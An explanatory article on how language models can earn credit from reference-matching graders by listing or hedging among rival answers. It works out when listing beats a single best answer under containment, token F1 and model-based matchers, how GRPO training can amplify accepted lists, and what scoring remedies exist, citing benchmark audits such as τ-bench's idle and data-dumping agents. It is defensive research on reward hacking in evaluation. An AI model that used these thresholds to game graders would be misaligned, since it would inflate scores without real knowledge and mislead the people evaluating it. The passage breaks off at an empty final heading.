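# Listing and hedging answers to win credit from graders that hold a reference answer

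## What does it mean to list or hedge answers for a grader that holds the reference?

Developers often test a language model on factual questions by comparing each response with a stored correct answer, called the reference answer (or "gold answer" or "ground truth" in some papers). The program or model that compares them is a reference-matching grader. Suppose a question asks which rocket launched the first spacecraft to approach Uranus, and the reference is "Titan IIIE". A model may respond "Titan IIIE or Saturn V". Some graders mark this correct because it contains the reference, although the person asking would still not know which rocket it was. Listing answers like this, or hedging among them, can raise a test score without any gain in knowledge. If developers also use the grades to train the model, such responses can become more common.

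### Why graders need a reference

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. If the set holds a single string, a program can compare the text. But most questions allow too many paraphrases to write down.

Multiple choice avoids the difficulty by offering one correct option among wrong ones, but the options can reveal a lot about which one is correct. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the answer options without the questions. It picked the right option 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with ten options per question, where guessing yields 10%.

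A language model can also grade free-form answers without a reference answer. On a set of hard mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3's grades agreed with the true grades at a level of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given the reference answer, the same model reached 0.98, and a model several hundred times smaller reached 0.97. The reference lets the grader check whether two answers match instead of solving the problem itself. Grading against a reference works best when the question has one correct answer. For their comparison with human graders, Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that both annotators found specific enough and uniquely answerable, which left 126 of the 198 questions in the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond.

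Training uses references for much the same reason. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts rewards based only on the question and response with rewards that also use the reference. Developers of reasoning models rely on the second kind. According to the paper, DeepSeek-R1's developers scored responses with fixed rules to prevent reward hacking (gaining reward without doing the task as intended), while Seed1.5-Thinking's developers used a model as the grader to get a more precise signal.

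### From grade to reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored higher. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for agents that search the web before they answer. The agent reasons, calls search tools, reads pages, and finally writes an answer between two tags. Every step before the end earns zero. The grader then gives the whole run one score based only on the text between the tags, and a run without an answer earns nothing.

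The training algorithm then compares several runs on the same question (eight in Wan and colleagues' first set-up). In the simplest version, it subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward, then makes the tokens in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely. If every run earns the same reward, the question has no effect on training.

Suppose seven runs answer "Saturn V" and earn 0, while an eighth answers "Titan IIIE or Saturn V" and earns 0.57 under a word-overlap grader described below. The average is 0.07, so the update strengthens the run with the list by 0.50 and weakens each of the others by 0.07. This can happen without the policy planning to deceive anyone, because the update reinforces whatever wording scored.

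This arithmetic does not establish that real policies drift toward lists. A researcher can show that a grader accepts a list by writing one by hand. A researcher can also prompt a model to list its candidates, and the model may then score well. But only evidence from training runs can show that a model in training starts listing answers without being told to.

### Five graders, one question

Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer equals the reference and 0 otherwise. Before comparing, the program normalises both texts; Wan and colleagues' version lowercases them and strips punctuation. If the dataset stores several references for a question, the answer only has to equal one of them. A containment check (also "substring match" or "cover exact match") gives 1 if the reference string appears anywhere in the response.

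Token recall and token F1 count words. Let G be the set of words in the response, T the set of words in the reference, and C the words they share. Then

precision P = |C| / |G|, recall R = |C| / |T|, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2|C| / (|G| + |T|).

Extra words in the response don't affect recall, but they lower F1 because each one enlarges G, the set of words in the response. Wan and colleagues' definition uses sets, so a repeated word counts once.

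The fifth grader, an answer matcher, is a language model that reads the question, the reference and the response and checks whether the response agrees with the reference.

The Uranus question comes from Bamboogle, one of the benchmarks that Wan and colleagues use. The table applies the definitions to some possible responses. The last column shows how a careful reader would judge each response, with "open" where the verdict depends on the matcher's instructions.

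| Response | Exact match | Containment | Token recall | Token F1 | Answer matcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan IIIE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | correct |
| It was launched on a Titan IIIE | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 | correct |
| Titan IIIE or Saturn V | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | open |
| Probably Titan IIIE, not Saturn V | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | correct |
| Saturn V, not Titan IIIE | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | incorrect |
| Titan IIIE. It was a Saturn V | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 | open |
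| A Titan rocket | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | open |
| A passage of 98 different words, "Titan IIIE" among them | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | open |
| Saturn V | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | incorrect |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not correct |

The containment check and token recall give full credit to "Saturn V, not Titan IIIE", which denies the right answer. Token F1 rates that denial as highly as the list, and rates both above a correct full sentence only because they are shorter. None of the word-based graders checks what a response asserts. Exact match avoids the problem only by rejecting everything except the bare string, so it also rejects two responses that any reader would accept. Whether a list beats a single best guess depends on the grader and on how likely each candidate is to be right.

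Word overlap fails on ordinary answers too. Wan and colleagues found that F1 gave "June 16, 1909" a score of 0.67 when the reference was "June 16, 1911", and gave "Autocrat" a score of 0 when the reference was "one person". They name seven earlier studies that trained search agents on F1. Fixed rules can also do badly outside mathematics. Yan and colleagues tested a widely used rule-based checker on free-text answers, half of them correct. It judged 51.6% of them correctly, about the same as guessing. The best language models in the same test judged more than 90% correctly.

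Results like these have led developers to use answer matchers. Wan and colleagues replaced F1 with a cheap model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, whose verdicts agreed with those of the stronger Gemini-2.5-Flash on 97.62% of 1,176 answers.

High agreement on ordinary answers does not show how a matcher treats lists. Chandak and colleagues write that they did not study candidates that give vague or multiple answers in the hope of passing the matcher. Under their guidelines, human annotators could accept a response that differed from the reference in format or specificity only if it was a superset of the reference. This rule concerns extra detail, but read literally, it could also allow a list that includes the reference.

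### Forms of response

An uncommitted list names two or more rival answers and does not choose one. Many lists are good answers because their items are not rivals. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, includes one about African flags whose reference is "Benin and Madagascar", so a response has to name both countries. A trivia question about the palace where Henry VIII was born has two stored references, "Greenwich Palace" and "Palace of Placentia". Both names refer to the same building, so a response that gives both still commits to one answer.

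A committed hedge expresses doubt or mentions rival answers but settles on one, as in "Probably Titan IIIE, not Saturn V". It can look much like the list "Titan IIIE or Saturn V", and it even scores slightly worse under F1. But a list contains the reference whichever of its answers that turns out to be. If the reference were "Saturn V" instead of "Titan IIIE", the list would still contain it, while the committed hedge would be wrong.

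It also tells the reader which answer to act on and how far to trust it. A grader that penalizes any expression of doubt would discourage honest statements of uncertainty. Some wordings are borderline, such as "Titan IIIE, or possibly Saturn V", which leans toward one answer without fully committing to it. A grader needs some rule for such cases.

Several other responses also avoid staking the grade on one answer:

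- A right answer followed by a contradiction, such as "Titan IIIE. It was a Saturn V", asserts two incompatible things. It differs from a list mainly in grammar, though a grader that stops at the first match would never notice the second claim.
- A vague answer fits many possible references. "A Titan rocket" would suit a Titan II as well as a Titan IIIE.
- A dump of retrieved text hands over a passage that contains the reference somewhere and leaves the reader to find it. Containment checks give it full credit, while F1 gives it almost none.

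A model that abstains declines to answer, giving up the credit it could have tried to get by listing several answers. Graders in the style of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, give abstentions a separate label, NOT_ATTEMPTED.

The uncommitted list is the central case. Contradictions, vague answers and dumps also count when they earn credit the same way, by fitting more than one possible reference. Committed hedges and abstentions matter as a contrast, because a rule against lists can easily penalize them too.

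### Earlier rules in TREC and school examinations

This problem arose long before language models. TREC, a series of evaluations of search technology run by the US standards institute NIST, has had a question-answering track since 1999. In the track's early years, according to TREC's *Question Answering Collections*, systems returned up to five short snippets of text per question, in ranked order. A question's score was one divided by the rank of the first snippet that contained a correct answer, so a correct answer in second place earned a half. A system was therefore allowed to offer several candidates, but it earned less credit if it ranked the correct one lower. In 2001 a system could also return "NIL" to indicate that the collection held no answer. Unlike "I don't know", this reply could be right or wrong.

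Human assessors judged the snippets, but reusing their judgments on a new system's output was harder because two systems seldom return exactly the same string. *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000) attributes the difficulty to answer strings having no equivalent of the document identifiers that make ordinary search results easy to compare. TREC partly solved this with a script that accepted any string matching one of the question's answer patterns. This is close to a containment check and has a similar weakness. TREC notes that the patterns cannot detect an answer that the cited document fails to support.

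The 2002 track changed what counted as a response. Answer strings had to consist of nothing more or less than an answer, as Voorhees describes in *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*. Read literally, this rule excludes both a surrounding passage and a second candidate answer.

AQA, an English examination board, prints a more explicit rule at the front of every mark scheme for its GCSE science papers, which pupils usually sit at 16. AQA's *Marking and improving student outcomes in AO2-focused questions* (2019) explains that the rule applies when a student gives more responses than the question asks for, and that the principle is "right + wrong = wrong". Each error cancels one correct response. If a question asks for two planets for two marks, a student who writes "Neptune, Mars, Moon" gets one mark, and a student who writes "Neptune, Sun, Mars, Moon" gets none.

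Some wrong statements don't carry the penalty. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* uses "NOT" for a wrong answer that cancels an otherwise correct alternative and "IGNORE" for one that the examiner can disregard. AQA likewise does not penalise neutral extras. In one of its examples, a one-mark question asks for the pH of an acidic solution. "Red, 5" earns the mark because AQA treats the colour as neutral, but "green, 5" earns nothing. Token F1 would give both responses 0.67 if the stored reference were "5".

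## When does listing several answers earn more than giving the best one?

Suppose a model has several candidate answers to a question, with probabilities p1 ≥ p2 ≥ p3 and so on, and at most one of them matches the reference. The best single guess matches with probability p1. A list of the top k candidates contains the reference with probability S_k, the sum of the k largest probabilities. A list is more likely to contain the reference, but some graders give a list that contains it less credit than a single matching answer.

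Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, study the same choice for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into fixed classes and may return a set of classes when unsure. A set of k classes earns a credit g(k) if it includes the right class and 0 if it doesn't, so

expected score = g(k) × S_k.

Lists of the same length earn the same credit if they contain the reference answer. The best list of k answers is therefore the k most probable candidates, and the model only has to choose k.

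### Word-based graders

Suppose each answer is one word and the grader strips out the commas between answers. Under a containment check, g(k) = 1, so a list of k answers scores S_k on average. Under exact match, any list of two or more scores 0. Under token F1, a list that contains the reference has recall 1 and precision 1/k, so its F1 is 2/(k + 1). The expected score for a list of k is therefore 2·S_k/(k + 1).

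The table shows the expected scores when the four likeliest candidates have probabilities 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10.

| Candidates listed | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Under containment, an extra candidate can never lower the score, so the model does best by listing as many as it can. F1 weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. Two answers beat one when 2(p1 + p2)/3 > p1, which simplifies to p2 > p1/2. More generally, the next candidate is worth adding when its probability exceeds half the expected F1 of the list so far. In the example, the second candidate's probability of 0.20 is more than half of 0.30, but the third's 0.15 is less than half of 0.333, so the best list has two items. Mortier and colleagues prove that for F1 and similar rules, once the expected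 score starts to fall, it keeps falling, so the model can stop at the first candidate that fails the test.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) finds the same factor of one half. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, it maximizes F1 by accepting every label whose probability exceeds half the best achievable F1. The paper also shows that a classifier with no information does best by accepting every label. Similarly, with ten equally likely candidates, one guess earns an F1 of 0.10 on average, while a list of all ten earns 0.18.

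Small changes in wording change the F1 threshold for listing two answers. The word "or" counts as an extra token, so "A or B" with one-word answers has an F1 of 0.5 when it contains the reference, and its expected F1 is never higher than that of the likelier answer alone. With two-word answers, such as "Titan IIIE or Saturn V", the list has the higher expected F1 if the probability that the second answer is correct (p2) is more than three quarters of the probability for the first (p1).

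Overlap between the candidates also matters, because a wrong guess then gets partial credit. If the candidates are June 16, 1909 and June 16, 1911, a wrong guess scores 0.67, and writing the date with both years scores 0.86 whichever is right. Here too, listing both years raises the expected score only if the less likely year is more than three quarters as likely as the other.

### Answer matchers that accept some lists

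An answer matcher may accept a list on one occasion and reject it on another. Let a be its acceptance rate, the share of lists containing the reference that it marks correct. If it always accepts a correct single answer and always rejects a list without the reference, a list of k earns a·S_k, and listing pays when

a > p1/S_k.

In the example, listing earns more than giving the best answer only if the matcher accepts enough of the lists that contain the correct answer: more than 60% for two-item lists, 46% for three-item lists or 40% for four-item lists. On an easier question with p1 = 0.90 and p2 = 0.05, the threshold for a two-item list is about 95%. With ten equally likely answers, the threshold for listing all ten is 10%.

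So listing can still earn more on hard questions even when the matcher rejects most lists. A model that lists only when it is unsure gets this benefit without losing credit on easy questions. If the matcher wrongly rejects a tenth of correct single answers, the threshold for three items drops from 46% to 42%. The threshold also drops if the matcher sometimes accepts a list that doesn't contain the reference.

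The threshold is never below 1/k, because no listed candidate has a probability above p1 and S_k is therefore at most k·p1. If a matcher accepts less than half of two-item lists, less than a third of three-item lists and so on, and makes no other errors, then listing never earns more than giving the best answer on any question. How far real matchers are from that standard has to be measured.

### How training amplifies one accepted list

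GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, extends the simple group comparison by dividing each response's difference from the average reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, sets the strength of the update for that response.

Suppose that in a group of eight responses, one accepted list earns 1 and seven single answers earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the list's advantage is +2.65 and each single answer's is −0.38. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the general formula, in which each of m successes among n responses gets √((n − m)/m) and each failure gets −√(m/(n − m)). If lists spread until seven of the eight responses are accepted lists, each list gets +0.38 and the remaining response, a wrong single answer, gets −2.65.

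The exact figures depend on the implementation. Wan and colleagues compute the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n, which would give the list +2.47 and the others −0.35. The variant Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, which gives the list +0.875 and the others −0.125.

The +2.65 applies to one response, and the update from the whole group is smaller. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO's update on a question equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the contrast between its successful and failed responses. That standard deviation is 0.33 when one response in eight succeeds and 0.50 when half do. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the contrast would be multiplied by 0.11 and 0.25 instead, so the division gives rare successes relatively more weight.

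Groups of responses with identical rewards still have no effect on the policy. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates. If every response that gives one answer fails, the group affects the policy only when another response lists several candidates and passes. That list is then the only success the policy can learn from, and this happens on hard questions, where the acceptance threshold is lowest.

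This can happen even if lists are rare. Wan and colleagues sample eight responses to each of 64 questions per batch. If 1% of responses were lists, each batch would contain about five lists.

But one lucky list doesn't fix the direction of training, because rejected lists lose probability along with other failures. Suppose the policy either lists or gives its best single answer, and a share x of its responses are lists. If the algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing, the average push toward listing is proportional to

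x(1 − x) × (expected reward of a list − expected reward of the best single answer).

As before, lists spread only if they earn more reward on average than single answers. Training pushes toward lists only weakly while they are rare. For the same difference in reward, the push is about 25 times stronger when half the responses are lists than when 1% are.

### Dividing the credit

A simple remedy is to give a list of k items 1/k of the credit if it contains the reference. Its expected score is S_k/k, the average of the k largest probabilities. An average can't exceed its largest member, so S_k/k ≤ p1 and no list beats the best single answer. A list ties with that answer only when all the listed candidates are equally likely. In the running example, the scores for k = 1 to 4 are 0.30, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.19.

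The credit has to depend on the length of the list. TREC's early question-answering track gave one divided by the *rank* of the first correct answer, so adding lower-ranked candidates never lowered the score. Under that rule, the expected credit for the same four candidates would be 0.30, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.475 as the list grew.

Mortier and colleagues also prove the 1/k result but regard it as a defect. In their example, ten of a hundred classes have probability 0.1 each. They consider the set of ten the best response, yet 1/k credit gives it the same expected score as a guess at one of them. They therefore recommend rules with g(k) above 1/k. Two rules they describe as typical give 0.65 or 0.80 to a two-item set that contains the right answer, so in the running example the set would earn 0.325 or 0.40 on average, against 0.30 for one answer. Researchers still use rules of this family, as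 *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) shows.

The disagreement over rewarding lists is about what the answer is for. A doctor can use a short list of possible diseases to decide which tests to order, so it makes sense to reward a classifier for producing one. That reason doesn't apply to a benchmark that reports the share of questions a model answered correctly.

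*Addressing the Shortcomings of Traditional Multiple-Choice Tests* (Otoyo and Bush, 2018) reports a trial of 1/k credit with 75 first-year computing students. They answered each four-option question twice, once choosing a single option and once choosing as many as they liked, with 1/k credit if the right answer was among their k choices. Of the 200 test papers analysed, 101 scored higher with single choices and 52 scored higher with 1/k credit. Otoyo and Bush had expected a small gap like this, because cautious students sometimes ticked their first and second choices when the first alone was right. Of the students who answered a questionnaire, 44% felt less stressed under 1/k credit and 24% felt less stressed under the ordinary rule.

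In reinforcement learning, 1/k credit can fail for a reason that doesn't arise in exams. The proof concerns average reward, but GRPO rescales rewards within each group by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose ten candidates are equally likely, and one response lists all ten while seven others each guess one at random. Both strategies earn 0.1 on average. In 48% of such groups, all seven guesses fail and only the list earns a reward. Rescaling then turns its 0.1 into an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had earned full marks. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the list's advantage is +1.16, despite the equal average rewards. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the list's average advantage is zero.

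### Deducting marks for wrong items

Another option is to deduct marks for each wrong answer, which multiple-choice examiners call negative marking. The usual deduction on a question with n options is 1/(n − 1) of a mark, which makes a random guess worth zero on average.

That deduction doesn't remove the incentive to list. If each wrong item loses d points, a list of k items scores S_k − d(k − S_k) on average. This sum has a separate term for each candidate, so including a candidate with probability p raises the expected score when p > d/(1 + d). At the usual deduction this threshold is 1/n, so the best strategy is to tick every option that is more likely than chance.

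In Otoyo and Bush's example of a chess question, a player who has ruled out two of the four options but can't choose between the others gets 0.67 by ticking both. In an ordinary test, the player would have to guess and would average 0.50.

The deduction for each wrong answer has to be a full mark to rule out lists altogether. The threshold for including an answer is then a probability of one half, which two rival answers can't both exceed. But this deduction also penalises honest best guesses. The model in the running example would average −0.40 by giving its 30% candidate, so it should abstain.

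A grader can avoid that problem by setting a minimum score of zero for each question. A single wrong answer then loses no marks, and deducting half a mark per wrong item is enough to discourage listing. A two-item list containing the reference earns 0.5, the same as under 1/k credit, and longer lists earn 0. AQA's rule is stricter on a one-mark question, where one wrong item cancels the mark. Free-form questions have no fixed number of options, so the designer has to choose the deduction anyway. Penalizing long responses works similarly, but it also discourages useful explanation.

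Negative marking can also distort scores by making them depend partly on students' willingness to gamble. Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, point out that the usual penalty doesn't fully discourage students with partial knowledge from guessing. Risk-averse students, meanwhile, leave questions blank even when a guess would help them on average.

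Their alternative was elimination testing, in which students cross out the options they think are wrong. Students can commit to one answer by crossing out all the others, or show that they are unsure by leaving two or more. They compared it with negative marking in real exams taken by 683 medical students, using a version of the scoring designed not to inflate grades. Under elimination testing, students left fewer blanks and appeared to guess less, and average grades were similar.

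Other exam rules also deliberately give credit for partial knowledge. Frandsen and Schwartzbach's *A singular choice for multiple choice* (2006) argues that five axioms leave only one acceptable rule when students may tick several boxes. In the derivation given in the lecture slides *Multiple Choice Grading*, a student who ticks *a* of *k* boxes, including the right one, earns log(*k*/*a*). With four options and logarithms to base 2, ticking only the right box earns 2 points, and ticking it along with one other earns 1 point. Danvy and Rasmussen's *Singular Choices for Multiple Choice* (2016) revises the rule after a decade of use in a first-year university course.

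*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies several exam scoring rules to 31 language models on multiple-choice benchmarks. Negative marking ranked the models much as plain accuracy did, while elimination scoring changed the order more. GPT-5 models rarely abstained when wrong answers were penalized, whereas Command-R+ often did. Llama-3.1 models tended not to eliminate options.

### Attaching a probability to each candidate

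One rule in *Check The Scoreboard* asks for a single answer plus a confidence level, so the model can express doubt without adding a second answer. Low confidence scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, medium scores 2 or −2, and high scores 3 or −6. Medium therefore has the highest expected score when the answer has between a two-thirds and a four-fifths chance of being right, and high does above that.

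Proper scoring rules extend this idea to exact probabilities. A scoring rule is proper if the best expected score comes from stating one's true probability. The Brier score, a common example, is the squared gap between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q = p. A plain reward of 1 or 0 gives no reason to state p accurately. As *SanSi* (2026) explains, the expected reward is then highest when the model puts all its probability on one option.

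*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. A model that honestly states its probability p of being correct earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so its most likely answer is still the best one to give.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) ask the model for K different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty. When there is only one reference, that number is 1 if the list contains the reference and 0 otherwise. In the running example, an honest model would earn 0.09 for one candidate, 0.32 for two and 0.48 for three, so longer lists still earn more. They want the model to cover several possibilities, and they fix K in the prompt to keep the list from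 growing.

To stop rewarding coverage, a grader can drop the first part and use only the Brier penalty, summed over all possible answers, treating any answer the model leaves out as having probability zero. Honestly listing a candidate of probability p then reduces the expected penalty by only p², or 0.04 for the 20% candidate. Claiming certainty in the top candidate, instead of giving its true 30%, raises the expected penalty by 0.49. Under this rule, a list earns more only to the extent that its probabilities are informative. The grader also has to recognise duplicates, or a model could split its probability between two names for the same thing.

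Refusals to answer also need a scoring rule. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses four-option questions, treats a refusal as a random choice with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better calibrated than they are.

Training a model to list several answers can make its first answer less accurate. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to give three answers at a time. On a medical diagnosis task with several correct diagnoses per patient, its three answers contained more correct diagnoses than three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer (an average of 0.79 against 0.62 on their coverage measure). But its first answer was right only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model. When both kinds of training included the confidence penalty, the figures were 43% and 55%.

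The stated confidences were also inaccurate on hard questions. In one test, Puri and colleagues removed relevant paragraphs from trivia questions that had a single reference answer. The model's three answers included the reference less than 30% of the time, yet the confidences it gave them tended to add up to 100%. Training with a proper scoring rule should in principle have corrected this, but it didn't. Puri and colleagues attribute the problem to a habit the model had before the training, which exploration during training failed to break.

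### Giving a less specific answer

A model can also hedge with a less precise answer, such as "around 2020" when it is uncertain between 2019 and 2020. Like a list, this covers several possibilities, but it makes a single claim. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) treats precision as a scale. A specific answer rules out almost everything else, a vaguer one rules out less, and an abstention rules out nothing.

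Their method is meant to find the right point on that scale. For each question in SimpleQA, they sampled 100 answers from Llama-3-8B and grouped those that meant the same thing. They started with the most common answer and added the most similar ones first, so "2019" would join "2020" before "2016" did. At each step, GPT-4o wrote a vaguer claim that covered all the answers included so far. They then used half the questions to find how many of the sampled answers a claim had to cover to reach a chosen accuracy. On the other half, accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range. The guarantee applies to the set of questions as a whole, so any particular answer can still be wrong.

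Hedged answers give less information. A model that Jiang and colleagues trained on such rewrites left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level. For the claim that a Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994, it kept the full date when asked for a guess and gave only the year when asked to be somewhat confident. When asked to be confident, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate", which is safer than the exact date but almost useless.

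Jiang and colleagues rewrote SimpleQA's grading instructions because a grader that penalised vagueness would defeat the purpose of the method. They told the grader to accept "2004, 2005" when the reference is "2004", and "Something" when the reference is "Lion". Accuracy under these instructions isn't comparable with ordinary SimpleQA scores, such as the 38.2% reported for GPT-4o.

Such a grader makes sense for checking whether a claim is true, as long as something else limits how vague the claim can be. In this method, the accuracy target sets that limit by determining how far the system broadens an answer. If the grader were the only training reward, it would give full credit to the vaguest answer available. Even without such training, Llama-3-8B often replaced names with "someone" or "something" when Jiang and colleagues prompted it to make its claims less specific.

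## How often do existing graders credit a list that contains the right answer?

By definition, a containment check accepts every list that contains the reference string. Benchmarks differ in how many tasks rely on such a check and in how easily one response can cover all the possible answers. An answer matcher can reject such a list, so only tests can show how often it accepts one. The responses in the tests below come from ordinary models, trivial programs, or models that researchers told to game the grader, and none of the tests involves training.

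### Containment checks in agent benchmarks

Agentic benchmarks give a model tools and a multi-step task, such as handling a customer's request to cancel a flight, and grade the outcome. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) collected 17 of these benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that won academic awards. They used these and other sources to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which sets out the conditions a sound benchmark should meet. They applied it to ten of the benchmarks, scoring each item 1 or 0, and ran experiments to confirm the faults they found.

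Three items concern containment checks. The grader should handle negation, so that "Saturn V, not Titan IIIE" doesn't pass. It should not credit a response that systematically lists every possible answer (item O.b.2). And the reference should be complex enough that a guess is unlikely to match it. Only two of the ten benchmarks use containment checks, and both failed all three items. They are τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline and shop customers, and WebArena, in which an agent uses websites.

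Zhu and colleagues derived O.b.2 from problems in these same two benchmarks, so the failures are unsurprising. A 0 on this item means only that the benchmark doesn't specify how its grader handles such lists. It doesn't measure how many tasks a listing agent could pass, which they tested separately on τ-bench.

τ-bench checks whether the agent left the database in the right state and, on some tasks, whether its replies contain a required text. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund, and the agent should refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. The database should then stay as it is, and the task requires no particular text, so an agent that does nothing passes. Other tasks also leave the database unchanged but require a short text such as "4". An agent that outputs all the data it can find will include that text somewhere.

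Experiments in the appendix of Zhu and colleagues' paper show that τ-bench's failure on O.b.2 causes almost none of the 40% overestimate that their summary of findings attributes to it.

| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Retail tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |
| Difference | 2 points | 3.6 points |

The agent that outputs everything doesn't change the database either, so it passes the same impossible requests as the idle agent. Listing adds only 2 points on airline tasks, a twentieth of the agent's 40% score, and 3.6 points on retail tasks. These gains match the share of tasks in which, according to Zhu and colleagues, the reference is text from the database. The idle agent's 38% shows a serious fault in the grading, since an agent built on GPT-4o scored only 35%, but that fault has nothing to do with lists.

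These percentages also don't measure how much a real agent's score is inflated, because an agent that already answers the text questions properly gains nothing by dumping the database. The 2% and 3.6% may also leave out some tasks that listing could help pass. If a task requires both a database change and a text answer, the dumping agent fails because it never makes the change, but an agent that did make the change could list several candidates for the text and pass.

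For WebArena, Zhu and colleagues report an overestimate of 1.4% to 5.2%, which combines several faults. The containment check ignores everything in a response except the reference answer, so an agent could pass by copying out the contents of a page. On tasks whose reference is "N/A", a language model does the grading and accepts an empty reply. That model also makes mistakes. When a question asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport, it accepted 45 minutes plus 8 minutes, although the reference is 63 minutes. Zhu and colleagues don't say how much each fault contributes, so the share due to listing is unknown. They also caution that later revisions of the benchmarks may give different results.

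The developers could have found such faults by running a trivial agent on their own benchmarks. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, came with such a result, which was a search engine's score.

A containment check can look reliable when no model exploits it. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had nine models answer 400 trivia questions and compared 13 graders with human verdicts. The containment check ranked the models almost exactly as the human graders did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo achieved as a grader. But the prompts showed the models short example answers, and the chat models were also instructed to reply in a few words, so they had little room to list answers.

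### What agreement with human graders leaves out

Studies of answer matchers usually report how often they agree with people. In the trivia test by Thakur and colleagues, human graders' agreement with their own majority vote was 0.96 on Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement. The three best matchers, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B, reached the high 0.80s, but the scores they gave a model could still differ from the human scores by up to 5 points.

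Thakur and colleagues came close to testing lists when they sorted the errors in 900 answers from a small Llama model by type and checked how many of each type GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B caught. One type was an answer with too many entities. In their example, the question asks for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, and the response names all five and adds James I. Both graders marked 90.1% of such answers incorrect and accepted about 10%.

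An acceptance rate of 10% would be too low to reward any list of fewer than ten rival answers. But the Tudor response falsely asserts that all six people belong, rather than offering them as rival answers, and the question calls for five. "Titan IIIE or Saturn V" asserts nothing false, so the matcher has to decide whether an answer that doesn't choose deserves credit. The estimate is also rough, because this type made up 2.7% of the errors and so included at most about two dozen of the 900 answers.

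Vague answers passed far more often than answers that added a name. The same two matchers marked only 33.9% and 23.3% of under-specified answers incorrect, although human graders were told to count them as wrong. In the Tudor example, an under-specified answer would be "Edward" when the reference is "Edward VI".

The matchers also tended to err by accepting wrong answers. Thakur and colleagues modelled each grader as giving the right verdict with some probability and otherwise marking the answer correct at a fixed rate. They estimated that rate at 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.90 for Llama-3 70B. Such a bias would favour a list when a matcher is unsure how to grade it, though the study didn't test that directly. Llama-2 70B, one of the weaker graders, accepted many responses that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". Thakur and colleagues suggest that it may have been judging one of the reference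 answers instead of the response.

Newer models are better at matching responses to a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues graded 800 model responses on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond by hand, using web searches and calculators and averaging more than a minute per response. They compared their verdicts with those of several matcher models on the questions that had a unique answer. The small model Qwen3-4B agreed with the human graders almost as well as two people agreed with each other, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models were within the range of human agreement. The rankings of the tested models also stayed stable when the matcher changed.

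Their tests didn't cover lists, or what happens when a model optimises against the matcher. A weakness of this kind can have little effect on agreement figures. If one response in a hundred is a list, a matcher that wrongly accepts every list loses at most one percentage point of agreement. Chandak and colleagues suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that does well only with the matcher raises suspicion.

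### Prompting models to game the matcher

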